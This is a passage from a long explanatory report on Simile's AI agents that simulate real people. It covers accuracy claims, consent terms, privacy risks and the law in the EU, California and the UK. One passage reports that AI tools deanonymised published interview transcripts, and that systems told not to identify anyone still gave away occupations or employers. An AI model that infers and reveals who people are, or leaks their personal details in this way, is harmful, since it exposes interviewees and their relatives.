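| Responses | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Participants | More than 400,000 | 400,491 |
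| Scenarios or experiments | More than 200 | 210 |

All three figures match as closely as CVS's rounding allows, but neither CVS nor Simile identifies SocSci210 as the source. CVS credits the data in its white paper to its own analytics department unless otherwise noted. CVS Health's website describes the agents as modelled on data that includes interviews and past choices, whereas SocSci210 contains only academic experiments. On the Latent Space podcast, Park described a research model trained on experiments from an open-science platform and said that Simile does not sell it. He was talking about the model and did not name the data set in that passage, so his remark doesn't establish whether SocSci210 was the source.

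If the 2.9 million responses from 400,000 people are SocSci210, those people are participants in academic experiments. If CVS collected the data separately, they may be its customers. Either way, each person gave about seven responses on average, far fewer than an interview or a long survey would provide. A small number of people may have given many more, but then most gave fewer than seven.

News reports have made the figure sound more impressive. The Next Web, for example, reported that CVS "used 400,000 agentic twins" to study why patients don't take their medicine. The white paper gives 400,000 as the number of people who supplied data and does not claim that each has an agent.

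### What does "85 to 99 per cent accurate" measure?

Simile's broadest accuracy claim comes from its head of product, Mihika Kapoor. The Star reports that she puts the accuracy of its responses at between 85 and 99 per cent, depending on the scenario and the population. The article does not explain what Simile measured, how many questions it used or what it compared the agents with. The hosts of Latent Space repeated the range as accuracy "vs human focus groups", which makes the claim harder to interpret because focus groups are discussions and don't normally produce percentages.

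The same agents can have very different accuracy figures depending on the measure. Suppose 60 out of 100 people like a product. Their agents also give 60 favourable answers, but 20 of the people who like it have agents that don't, and 20 of the people who dislike it have agents that do. The agents match 60 per cent of individuals. If people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time, normalised accuracy, which divides the match rate by that consistency, is 75 per cent. If only the totals are compared, the agents are 100 per cent accurate, because both totals are 60.

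The 99 per cent at the top of Kapoor's range is unlikely to be the share of individual answers that agents match on ordinary opinion questions, because people in the Stanford study repeated their own GSS answers only about 80 per cent of the time. It could be a population total, a normalised score or the result on a very easy question.

Park was more precise on Sequoia's podcast. For surveys and experiments, Simile compares the spread of the agents' answers with the spread of people's, using a measure called total variation distance:

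distance = ½ × the sum, over all the options, of |share of people − share of agents|

The distance is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Park considers a distance below 0.15 "quite strong evidence for making decisions". That means an overlap of more than 85 per cent, and 85 per cent is the bottom of Kapoor's range. It was also the headline figure for normalised accuracy in the original Stanford study. Kapoor does not say whether the number comes from either of these.

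On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the gap between the two percentages. If a bank shows 59 per cent of people wanting a product when the real figure is 45, the distance is 0.14, which would meet Park's threshold. Many companies would launch the product at 59 per cent but hesitate at 45. A random survey of 1,000 people would usually come within about three points of the real figure.

With more options, the same threshold can be fairly hard to meet. If five options are equally popular, two random samples of 100 real people will differ by about 0.11 on average by chance. But a guess can also score fairly well. If 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the five points on a scale, an uninformed guess of 20 per cent for each will have a distance of 0.20, or an overlap of 80 per cent. A score of 85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a guess and a second sample of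 people would have scored.

Park gave one comparison on Latent Space, saying that leading general-purpose models score around 50 to 60 per cent for the general population and sometimes as little as 20 or 30 per cent for niche groups, and that customers get excited when Simile can raise this to 85 per cent. That would be a much larger advantage than the 12 points by which the best prompted Stanford agents beat demographic ones on the GSS. It may be real, particularly for groups that models have little data on, but Park did not say which measure or questions the scores were based on.

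When the hosts asked how Simile tests its simulations, Park began with the Stanford study. Narasimhan also cites that study in CVS's white paper, where he attributes it to Simile and reports its original results, including a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and real experimental effects. Those results do not come from Simile's commercial agents, and the correlation does not show how much the Stanford agents overestimated the effects.

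### Eight out of ten earnings-call questions

Simile claims it can predict what financial analysts will ask a company's executives. Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* opens with this claim. Park told Bloomberg that the model predicted eight of the ten questions on one call. TBPN Digest, summarizing another interview with Park, reports that Simile gets eight out of ten right on average, which would be far more impressive. But the summary also calls Percy Liang "Preston", so it may not accurately record what Park said.

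Analysts' questions are fairly predictable because they tend to be about profit margins, next year's forecast and whatever has recently gone wrong, and companies already prepare answers. A fair comparison would show how many of the ten questions the company's own staff, or an ordinary language model given transcripts of the last few calls, had predicted. Park argues that a general model trained on transcripts would make only superficial predictions, but the summary includes no test of this.

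The score also depends on how many guesses the model makes. A list of 100 questions will probably cover eight of the ten that analysts ask, but it isn't much help to an executive with one evening to prepare. The score depends on what counts as a match, too. "Will margins recover?" might or might not count as a prediction of "Why did pharmacy margins fall in the third quarter?"

This would be the easiest of Simile's claims to check, because anyone can read what analysts asked. Simile could give a third party ten predicted questions before each of 50 calls. Judges would then compare the real questions with Simile's list and with lists from a general-purpose model and a human expert, without knowing who wrote each list. Simile would not need its clients' permission if it predicted questions for calls at other companies.

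### What should an outside test report?

The best test of the main product would use questions written after Simile built the agents. An independent team could write them, publish its scoring rules, and put the questions to the agents and a random sample of real people at the same time. Simile would have to leave its agents and models unchanged until all the answers were collected. Some questions should cover products unlike any in the interviews, because the research gives the most reason to doubt the agents' accuracy there.

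The team should score some cheaper alternatives in the same way, including demographic agents running on a good general-purpose model, the same model asked directly to estimate the percentages, and forecasts by the client's staff. A second sample of real people would show how much of the error is unavoidable. To test whether Simile's agents resemble the people they are based on, the team would also need to ask those people the new questions and compare each person's answers with their agent's.

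An average error would not be enough, because it can hide large errors on some questions. Suppose a bank of agents is off by two points on 90 questions and by 32 points on another ten. Its average error is five points, the same as that of a bank that is off by five points every time. But a company that asks the first bank ten of these questions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer that is off by 32 points. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) proposes a method for estimating the whole range of errors, so that a client can see, for example, the error that 90 per cent of questions stay below. The estimate is deliberately cautious because the number of test questions is limited. The method can also show which of two simulators is closer to reality.

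The same data would show whether the confidence score works. If answers with high scores have small errors and very wrong answers have low scores, clients could use the agents safely, even if they are often wrong, by sending the low-scoring questions to real people. A reliable confidence score might be more useful to a company than a few extra points of average accuracy.

Simile could already publish its population model's score on SimBench, a public test that Hu and colleagues assembled from 20 data sets on human behaviour. A high score would not prove that the model can predict reactions to new products, because it may have seen some of the answers in training. But the score would let readers compare the model with its competitors on the same scale.

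## What did the people behind the agents agree to?

The participants in the Stanford study agreed to let academics, but not a company, build AI models of them, so Simile needs consent from other people for every agent it sells. The Stanford researchers have described their consent procedure in detail, but much less is public about what the people behind commercial agents have agreed to.

### The Stanford terms

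Park and colleagues spent more than six months developing the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board, which has to approve research on people. The main problem was that a two-hour interview about someone's life is hard to make anonymous. Software replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but a transcript contains many other clues to who is speaking. The researchers therefore warned participants that their personal history, political views and other details might come out by accident as other academics used the agents.

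The researchers also told participants that they would use the interviews to develop AI models that "aim to simulate how [participants] might behave in specific situations" or answer survey questions, and that they might let other researchers use the data and the agents for academic purposes. They warned that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and might infer more about a person than was possible in 2024. They promised to tell participants and reassess the risks if the models changed in a way that affected participants' privacy.

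This warning soon became relevant when the researchers gave the same interviews to Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model than the one they first used.

Participants can withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study. The researchers promise to honour deletion requests "to the best of our ability" for 25 years after the study's completion. Some qualification is sensible because the researchers cannot easily recall data that another university has already downloaded. The youngest participants were 18, so the promise to them expires when they are in their early forties.

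Each participant received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, $30 for the second round, and a bonus of up to $10 per round that depended on the economic games. The interview took about two hours, and the surveys typically took 55 minutes the first time and 50 the second, so participants earned about $24 an hour before bonuses. Payment did not depend on how often researchers later used a person's agent.

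So far, the researchers have shared less than the terms allow. Other academics can apply for the survey answers, with names removed, and for the agents' answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues have not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them. They have published their findings and code, so Simile can learn from the study without using anyone's interview.

### Consent for commercial agents

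In its launch announcement, Simile promises "dignity-respecting simulations grounded in consent". Joon Sung Park told Latent Space that the company recruits people "with consent, and with incentives". He said they know they are joining a community "to both share data and have themselves represented in different forms".

Simile's recruits therefore seem to know that the company will model them. Park did not say what Simile tells recruits about its clients, how long it keeps an agent, whether people can have their agents deleted, or how much it pays them. Web searches found no participant agreement or privacy policy from Simile, though recruits may see both when they sign up.

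Consent is harder to establish for data that Simile gets in other ways. Park named web scraping as a possible source of behavioural data, and said that some clients offer the company a limited view of what their users do. Someone who wrote a product review ten years ago has probably never heard of Simile. A client's customers may have accepted a privacy policy that lets the client share data with its suppliers, but few would expect this to include training a model of human behaviour.

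Gallup has a direct relationship with the people it interviews, but Marlar and Ritter do not say what it told these panel members about the agents or what it paid them. People join the panel to answer Gallup's surveys, and agreeing to a long interview is different from agreeing that an agent built from it may answer questions from Simile's customers. Gallup may well have asked for that permission separately. Its public promises, such as never presenting simulated answers as human ones, mainly protect people who read the results.

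CVS Health describes the 2.9 million responses behind its agents as "consented". It also says that its use of its own customer records to adjust the agents is "subject to consent and governance". "Consented" could mean that people agreed to answer some questions, that they let CVS analyse the answers, or that they let Simile build agents from them. A customer might agree to the first two but refuse the third.

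What they agreed to also depends on who they were. The totals match those of SocSci210, the public collection of academic experiments, but Sri Narasimhan of CVS told IT Brew that the responses came from interviews conducted by AI, which points to a different source. If the responses came from SocSci210, the participants had agreed to take part in academic research, which is very different from helping a pharmacy chain design its services.

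CVS's reuse of about 50 past studies raises a similar problem. Patients in an old study of prescription refills may have given permission for further research, but if the study predates agentic twins, nobody could have described one to them.

### What a commercial contract can contain

Conveo, another company that uses AI to interview people for businesses, has put its *Research Participation Agreement* online. Some of the figures are blank, so it may be a draft, and Simile's terms may be very different, but it is a useful example of how much a contract can settle in advance.

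Participants give recorded video interviews, and Conveo sells the recordings to several companies for their internal research. A separate panel company recruits the participants and keeps their names, while Conveo sees only a reference number. Conveo funds a payment for each completed interview, and the panel company passes it on to the participant.

People can withdraw at any time and keep what they have earned. Within 30 days, Conveo takes down their recordings and tells clients to make no new use of them. But clients may keep excerpts already in their internal documents, and Conveo may keep models it has trained on the interviews, as well as a version of the interview without the person's name, face or voice.

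The agreement lets Conveo train AI systems that simulate how groups of consumers respond, but not systems that imitate individuals, so Simile could not build its main product under these terms. Conveo promises not to build a model from a single participant's material or design one to reproduce a participant's particular views. It also promises never to "create an AI that presents itself as you personally".

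Conveo may show clips in its own marketing only if the participant has ticked a separate box. Another company can use a clip in an advertisement only after the participant has approved that particular use and received a separate payment for it. Conveo also cannot use a later version of the agreement to claim wider rights over interviews it already has. A company that builds agents could adopt similar terms, for instance by having participants tick a separate box to allow their agents to be used in work on political campaigns.

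### One decision and any number of questions

Someone with an agent decides once, and Simile can then use the agent in all its later studies. With ordinary surveys, people can refuse each one, see the questions and stop halfway through. Someone interviewed today can't know whether their agent will be used next year to review shampoo or to help a company prepare for a lawsuit. Park told Latent Space that Simile has not yet worked deeply in politics, where he thinks a company has to be particularly thoughtful, but that is a business decision Simile could change.

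One-off consent, which covers a single, named study, would avoid this uncertainty. It is easy to understand, but it would remove much of the reason for building agents from interviews. Park and colleagues advise collecting such detailed data only when the agents will serve many purposes, because collecting it is expensive.

The Stanford participants gave broad consent, which covers any later use within limits set at the start. Their consent was limited to academic research, which excludes a great deal. Consent limited to "market research" offers less protection, because it could cover work for a tobacco company, a bookmaker or a firm trying to discourage its staff from joining a union.

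Renewable consent means going back to people when a new use comes up. A company might just tell them about it, let them opt out, or leave their agents out unless they opt in. Asking about every question would be impractical, since each person would get a thousand requests if a client tested a thousand ideas. The company could instead ask once a year about types of client and subject.

Requiring people to opt in would still shrink the agent bank. In the Stanford study, more than a quarter of people dropped out between the first round and the second, even though the second came only two weeks later and paid $30. Ticking a box is much less work than 50 minutes of surveys, but after a year some people will have changed their email address or forgotten what they signed up for.

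Refusals could also bias the results. If people who disapprove of gambling keep their agents out of a bookmaker's study, the remaining agents will make betting look more popular than it is. Ordinary surveys have this problem too, because the people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree.

*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* provides some evidence about which arrangements people would accept. Alzughbi, Park (not Simile's chief executive) and Knijnenburg asked 157 American adults whether they would join various studies that involved talking to a language model. Each person judged 12 of 864 possible study descriptions, which varied in seven ways, including how anonymous the data would be, how long researchers would keep it, and whether they would contact people before reusing it. Participants said yes 61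 per cent of the time.

Anonymity had by far the largest effect on people's willingness to take part. People were also less willing if the researchers would reuse their data without contacting them again. Willingness did not clearly differ between telling people about new uses, letting them opt out and asking them to opt in. The choice between these arrangements clearly affected willingness only when researchers would keep the data indefinitely. Sharing data with other researchers and companies put people off if the data might identify them, but not if it was fully anonymous.

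A commercial agent built from an interview may combine the conditions that made people most wary, since the interview is hard to anonymise, the company can reuse it for years, and the clients are businesses. On this evidence, people would at least want to be told how companies use their agents. But Alzughbi and colleagues excluded studies with simulated participants. The conversations they described to people were about film recommendations or medical advice, and nobody had to imagine an AI version of themselves answering a stranger's questions. The participants were also deciding about hypothetical studies, and might have chosen differently about real ones.

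Participants' opinions varied widely. One wrote, "I honestly do not care who has my data", while another refused to join studies that gave no choice about reuse. A company could accommodate both by letting people choose their own terms, but it would have to explain those terms well, because only about 7 per cent of participants said they were very familiar with how research studies handle their data.

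### Paying for an interview or for its use

Companies that build agents can pay for an interview once and sell its use many times. If a company paid $60 for an interview and then asked the agent 10,000 questions, the person interviewed would have earned 0.6 cents per answer.

It could pay a royalty instead. At one cent per answer, asking 1,000 agents a question would add $10 to the client's bill, and a person whose agent answered 20 questions a day would earn $73 a year. Unlike a single payment, regular royalty statements would also show people how much clients were using their agents.

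Royalties would give people a reason to pretend to be senior executives, because clients would put the most questions to agents of people who are hard to reach. To pay royalties, the company would also need to keep a record linking each agent to its source person. A separate panel company could hold that record, as in Conveo's arrangement, but someone would still have to keep it for as long as the agent was in use. With a single payment, people at least get their money even if no client uses their agent.

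### Who can say no?

Some researchers object to replacing participants with simulations, even on generous terms, because it takes away people's power to refuse or correct what researchers do. Park and colleagues cite two works associated with this objection, *The illusion of artificial inclusion* by Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) and *Simulacrum of stories* by Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2025). A person in an interview can decline a question, object to its wording or correct the researcher's misunderstanding. An agent answers whatever the client asks, and the person it was built from may never find out how it answered.

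In the Stanford interviews, for example, the script covered experiences of arrest, and the AI interviewer had instructions not to force an answer if someone refused a question for privacy reasons. But if researchers later asked that person's agent about arrests, the model could still guess the answer from the rest of the interview.

In its white paper, CVS Health notes that ordinary research may require patients to relive bad experiences, or to explain that shame or fear kept them from taking their medicine. The company sees an advantage in questioning agents instead, because this spares patients the distress. Questioning agents also gives CVS answers on subjects that some of those patients would have chosen not to discuss.

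The usual reply is that agents bring more people's views into decisions. Park told Latent Space that companies like to say they listen to their customers but rarely do, because research is slow and expensive and people have limited time. He said he would never answer 1,000 survey questions for one company, even if he wanted to help. His agent could answer them, which Simile calls "representation at scale".

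This is a good reply when the company would otherwise have asked nobody. A designer choosing between two versions of a button would not commission a survey, and a rough idea of what customers think may be better than none. The reply is less convincing when agents replace research that would have gone ahead. On Simile's home page, the head of user research at Wealthfront says simulated customers help the firm find opportunities for its ongoing research, and CVS says simulations do not replace real-world research. But Park told Latent Space that much of the demand comes from places where companies have used human panels, which "we can now replace with agents". He immediately added that this did not really replace the panels, because the simulations are grounded in real people.

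An agent based on a real person may not convey that person's objections. For example, if a company had asked only Wang and Siu's agents about the audio tool, it would have missed most of the office workers who rejected it.

Simile could give source people some of this power back by showing them a sample of their agents' answers and letting them correct mistakes or withdraw the agent from certain subjects. Many people might not bother, and clients might not want outsiders to see their questions. But the corrections would also help Simile measure how accurate its agents are on the questions clients ask.

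## What privacy risks and legal rights does a modelled person have?

A long interview about someone's life creates four privacy risks. Someone who obtains the transcript may recognise the interviewee. The agent may tell a client something from the interview that the client was not meant to hear. It may also make claims about the interviewee that they never made themselves, which can do harm whether true or false. The interview also describes relatives, who have not consented.

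### Recognising someone without a name

Researchers usually protect people in interview data by removing names. This gives little protection to someone who tells their life story, because a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify them. Suppose a woman says that she teaches in a city with 200,000 adults, grew up in New Hampshire and has twins. About 100,000 of the adults are women. If one in 50 of them teaches, 2,000 remain. If one in 100 of those grew up in New Hampshire, 20 remain, and if one in 40 of those has twins, she is probably the only one. Software that searches for names would leave all of these facts in place.

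AI has made it much cheaper to act on such clues. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, then published them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available AI tools to link six of the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work to specific publications, some of them single-author theses. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the details that together identified the person.

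Some of the scientists had admitted to weak technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Scientists who discuss their publications are unusually easy to find. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent). They checked these in several rounds but had no list of the true identities, so they could not confirm the matches or tell how many people they had missed. They therefore wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best AI systems named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of these.

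Wen and Li then tried several ways of disguising 143 of the transcripts. The table gives the average success rate of 12 AI systems.

| Change to the transcripts | Share of characters changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Masking named people, places and so on | 0.4% | 62% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.5% | 46% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.6% | 35% |
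| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% |

With the names masked, at least one system still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of the transcripts. These figures are high partly because Wen and Li chose transcripts whose speakers at least one system had already identified correctly. The speakers had also put a lot about themselves online, so the results do not show how easily AI could identify an average member of the public.

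However, the test interviews contained only about 800 words from each speaker, whereas the average Stanford participant spoke nearly 6,500. A cousin or former boss might recognise a life story without searching the web. A company could also compare the story with its customer records.

The most effective ways to disguise an interviewee would probably make the agent less accurate, because they replace true details with false ones. In the Stanford study, bullet-point summaries preserved nearly all of the interview's benefit by keeping the facts, but those facts also identify people.

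These results all concern transcripts that an outsider can read. The Stanford interviews remain private, and Simile sells access to agents rather than transcripts, so recognising an interviewee would normally require a leak, a stolen password or a careless employee.

### What an agent can repeat or make up

A prompted agent answers every question with the person's interview transcript in the model's prompt, and the model can copy from it. If clients can only ask multiple-choice questions, they see little of the transcript. In an open-ended chat, which Simile offered in its 2025 developer guide, a client could ask about the person's childhood and get an answer close to what the person said in the interview.

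Instructing a model to withhold personal information does not reliably protect privacy. When Wen and Li told their AI systems not to identify anyone, the systems' average success rate at identifying people fell to 22 per cent. But 58 per cent of the responses that withheld a name still described the person, for example by giving their occupation, employer or field of research. The systems were trying to identify strangers rather than simulate a known person, but an agent instructed to protect the person it is modelled on could fail in the same way.

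*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that search databases and use other software, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of their work, not only in the final answer. In an agent bank, an engineer might see passages from an interview in the software's logs even if no client ever sees them.

An agent can also disclose information that appears nowhere in the interview by inferring it from what the person said. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) treats the inference of sensitive facts from harmless-looking text as a separate category of privacy incident. A person who mentions a strict diet, a monthly clinic visit and a drug's side effects may have revealed a diagnosis without naming it. If the model guesses the diagnosis correctly, it exposes something the person may have chosen to withhold.

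Wrong guesses are common too. The best prompted agents in the Stanford study were wrong on 27 per cent of GSS questions, so someone who read one agent's answers to 20 questions would see about five errors, with no way to tell which they were. For rare traits, false claims can outnumber true ones. Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 have a gambling problem, and 16 of their agents report it. If 10 per cent of the other 980 agents wrongly report one, that adds 98 false reports. Of the 114 agents that report a gambling problem, 86 per cent are then wrong about their source person.

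*PrivacyReasoner* (2026), which describes a system that models individual users' attitudes to privacy from their past comments, lists "false inferences about user beliefs" among the system's risks. Such errors only distort the client's results unless someone can connect an agent with its source person, in which case that person appears to have made false statements about themselves.

### Relatives who never agreed

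The Stanford interview includes questions about participants' families, including relatives' arrests. The participants consented to this, but the relatives and former spouses they describe did not. Replacing a participant's name does not protect these people, because anyone who recognises the participant can probably work out who "my older brother" is.

If a participant mentions a brother in prison, the brother is in a weaker position than the participant. He gets no warning or payment, and he probably doesn't know the interview exists, so he can't ask anyone to delete it. A company could instruct its interviewer to steer away from other people's health and legal troubles, or remove such passages before building the agent. That might make the agent less accurate, since growing up with a brother in prison may well affect a person's views on crime.

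### What the safeguards prevent

The simplest safeguard is to give clients only totals. If 600 out of 1,000 agents like a product, the client cannot tell which ones. But totals can still expose an individual when groups overlap. Suppose 30 agents in a group of 50 answer favourably, and the client then asks the same group without one member and gets 29 favourable answers. The missing agent's answer must have been favourable. Requiring groups of at least 40 would not prevent this, so the company would also have to block questions about nearly identical groups or add a small random error to each total.

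According to The Star, clients choose populations through Simile's web interface, which makes them less likely to look for one person. But according to the 2025 guide, clients could sort agents into custom groups, so the overlap problem could arise.

Access control protects the interviews. The first version of the Stanford paper described a plan for open access to totals on a fixed set of questions, with access to individual agents' answers on new questions only for researchers who passed a review. The review keeps out casual or openly commercial users, but it can't stop an approved researcher from being careless. Simile reportedly uses role-based access, which lets employees see only the data their job requires. This reduces the number of people who could leak a transcript, but it doesn't limit what an agent's answers reveal to a client.

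Simile also reportedly monitors for sensitive content. Such monitoring can catch a question about abortion or an answer that names an illness, but is less likely to catch a series of harmless-looking answers that together imply the illness.

An audit log records who has used an agent and for what, which lets people discover misuse but doesn't prevent it. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Park's team set up a log for every agent so that participants could see what their agents were doing. Park compared an agent to genomic data and said the person it portrays should own and control it. That is a demanding standard for a company that sells access to agents. Simile could show that it meets the standard by giving the people its agents portray a log like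 this.

### Deleting an agent

An agent that consists of a prompt is fairly easy to delete, because the model can't imitate the person without the transcript. The company also has to find and delete the backups and anything it derived from the transcript. The early Stanford agents, for example, included notes that a language model had written about each participant from the viewpoint of an economist, a psychologist and other experts. The agent's answers are harder to delete once clients have downloaded them.

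Data used for fine-tuning are much harder to remove. Each training example makes small changes to the same weights, so nobody can pick out the part that came from one interview. Deleting the transcript afterwards does not change the weights. The dependable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the data and retrain it without that person's data.

How difficult it is to retrain a model depends on how the company built it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned theirs by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. They could discard the adapter and train another without changing the existing model. Simile trains on a much larger and constantly growing collection, so retraining after every deletion request would be impractical. It could instead gather the requests and leave those people out of the next version, provided it told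 them how long that would take.

One person's data usually have little influence on a model trained on many people, and the model is unlikely to imitate that person well without their transcript in the prompt. But language models sometimes memorise unusual passages from their training data and repeat them, so a distinctive life story is more at risk than a survey answer that thousands of people share.

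### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives modelled people the broadest rights. It can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, so it may well cover any agents Simile builds of them.

Under the GDPR, an interview is personal data, and remains so after the company replaces the name with a code, if the company can still link the code to the person. The GDPR uses the term "profiling" for automated prediction of someone's "personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour". Building an agent to predict its source person's choices fits that description closely. Profiling is legal, but the company must have a legal basis for it and tell people about it.

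Stricter rules cover information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A life-story interview will touch on several of these, so a company would normally need explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules also protect information that reveals these things only indirectly. This suggests they would apply to an agent's guess about the sexuality of the person it models.

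People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of their data unlawful, but they can then have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for keeping them. There are also exceptions for research that erasure would seriously impair. Companies generally have to pass erasure requests on to anyone who received the data.

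It is less clear whether an agent's answers are personal data about the source person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were personal data about the candidate. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's answer, which is also an assessment of a person. A company might reply that it uses the answers only to estimate what a whole group thinks. That argument is plausible when the company combines answers from a large bank of agents, but much weaker when a client chats with one agent.

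In 2025 the Court held that coded data need not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A client that sees only yes-or-no answers could probably rely on this ruling, but one that received full transcripts would struggle to, because AI systems can often identify people from much shorter transcripts.

The GDPR does not say how erasure applies to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The Board also said that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. An interview used for fine-tuning may therefore still be covered by the law, though a deletion request does not always entitle a person to have the model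 retrained.

The GDPR also restricts automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An insurer might well break this rule if it consulted someone's agent before setting that person's premium. Testing a shampoo on the agent, by contrast, involves no decision about the person.

Relatives have rights too, because information about them is their own personal data, and the participant cannot consent on their behalf. A company that gets data about a relative from a participant must generally tell the relative, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Private companies can normally use data about criminal convictions and offences only where a law authorises it. A company running a commercial version of the Stanford interview would therefore have difficulty asking Europeans about a brother's criminal record.

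These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* says the position would keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for replacing names with codes, and simplify the use of data for AI training. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the changes would create "massive loopholes for AI". The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules continue to apply.

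### California and health records

In the United States, a person's rights depend heavily on where they live and who holds the data. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit companies above certain thresholds, so it could apply to Simile but not to Stanford. Its definition of personal information suits agents unusually well because it includes inferences drawn to build a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes" and abilities. Since 2025, the Act has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it.

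Californians can ask a company what it knows about them, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this right covers inferences the company generated itself. The right to deletion is narrower because it applies only to information the company collected from the person. That clearly includes the interview, but it's debatable whether it includes the agent's later answers. A company might also argue that California's privacy law doesn't cover its agents because it can't reasonably link them to anyone, but that would be hard to argue while it keeps the records it needs to pay people or interview them again.

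Health records have separate rules under HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, which applies to pharmacies, doctors, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. If CVS gave Simile identifiable prescription records, Simile would have to protect them under a contract with CVS. CVS could use the records without each patient's permission for some purposes, including parts of running its business, but it would generally need written permission to sell them or use them for marketing. The text of the rules does not make it obvious whether building an agent to test new pharmacy services counts as running the business.

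HIPAA stops applying to records once a company has properly de-identified them. The company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small. Both standards are easier to meet for a table of prescriptions than for a conversation about someone's illness. Patients can see their records and ask for corrections, but HIPAA gives them no general right to have the records erased.

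HIPAA's protection also depends on who holds the information. If a woman joins Simile's panel on her own and tells its interviewer about her antidepressants, HIPAA will usually not apply to what she says, even though it covers CVS's record of the same prescription. Some states fill part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that HIPAA does not cover, including facts that a company infers from other data, and lets people sue.

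The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from its users' photos. Everalbum did not make agents, but the settlement shows that an American regulator can require a company to delete a trained model as well as the data.

### Who owns an imitation of someone's opinions?

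Laws on voice and likeness mostly address imitations that an audience could recognise. Frida Alim, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes several that apply to digital clones. Illinois requires consent before a company collects a voiceprint, a measurement of the voice that can identify the speaker, and people can sue for up to $5,000 per violation. A company might make voiceprints if it compares voices to catch people signing up twice, but may never do so if it only transcribes spoken interviews.

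California's Assembly Bill 2602 covers contracts that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness for work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a contract may be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended use, unless a lawyer or a union represented the person. An agent replaces a kind of work, since the person it models might otherwise have been paid to answer surveys. But a text-only agent with no name doesn't reproduce anyone's voice or, in the ordinary sense, their likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, has the same gap.

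A modelled person could argue that "likeness" should include a detailed imitation of their personality. The argument would be weak if nobody who sees the agent's answers can tell whom it imitates. It would be stronger if a company advertised the agent under the person's name or gave it their voice.

In the UK, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah has proposed a law that would cover opinions directly. According to its official UK Parliament page, the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) would regulate software that uses personal data for "modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". Onwurah's summary of the proposal, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, defines a digital twin broadly enough to include a simulation of someone's values or personality. Nobody could create one without the person's explicit consent, and children under 13 could not give it. Some uses, such as educational research,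 would be exempt.

Onwurah mainly targets technology platforms that build such models from people's purchases and viewing habits without their knowledge. A company that interviews people and asks for explicit permission to model them would have less to change, but it would also need explicit permission from anyone it modelled from a client's customer records. The bill was still in its early stages in the House of Commons in September 2026. *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.
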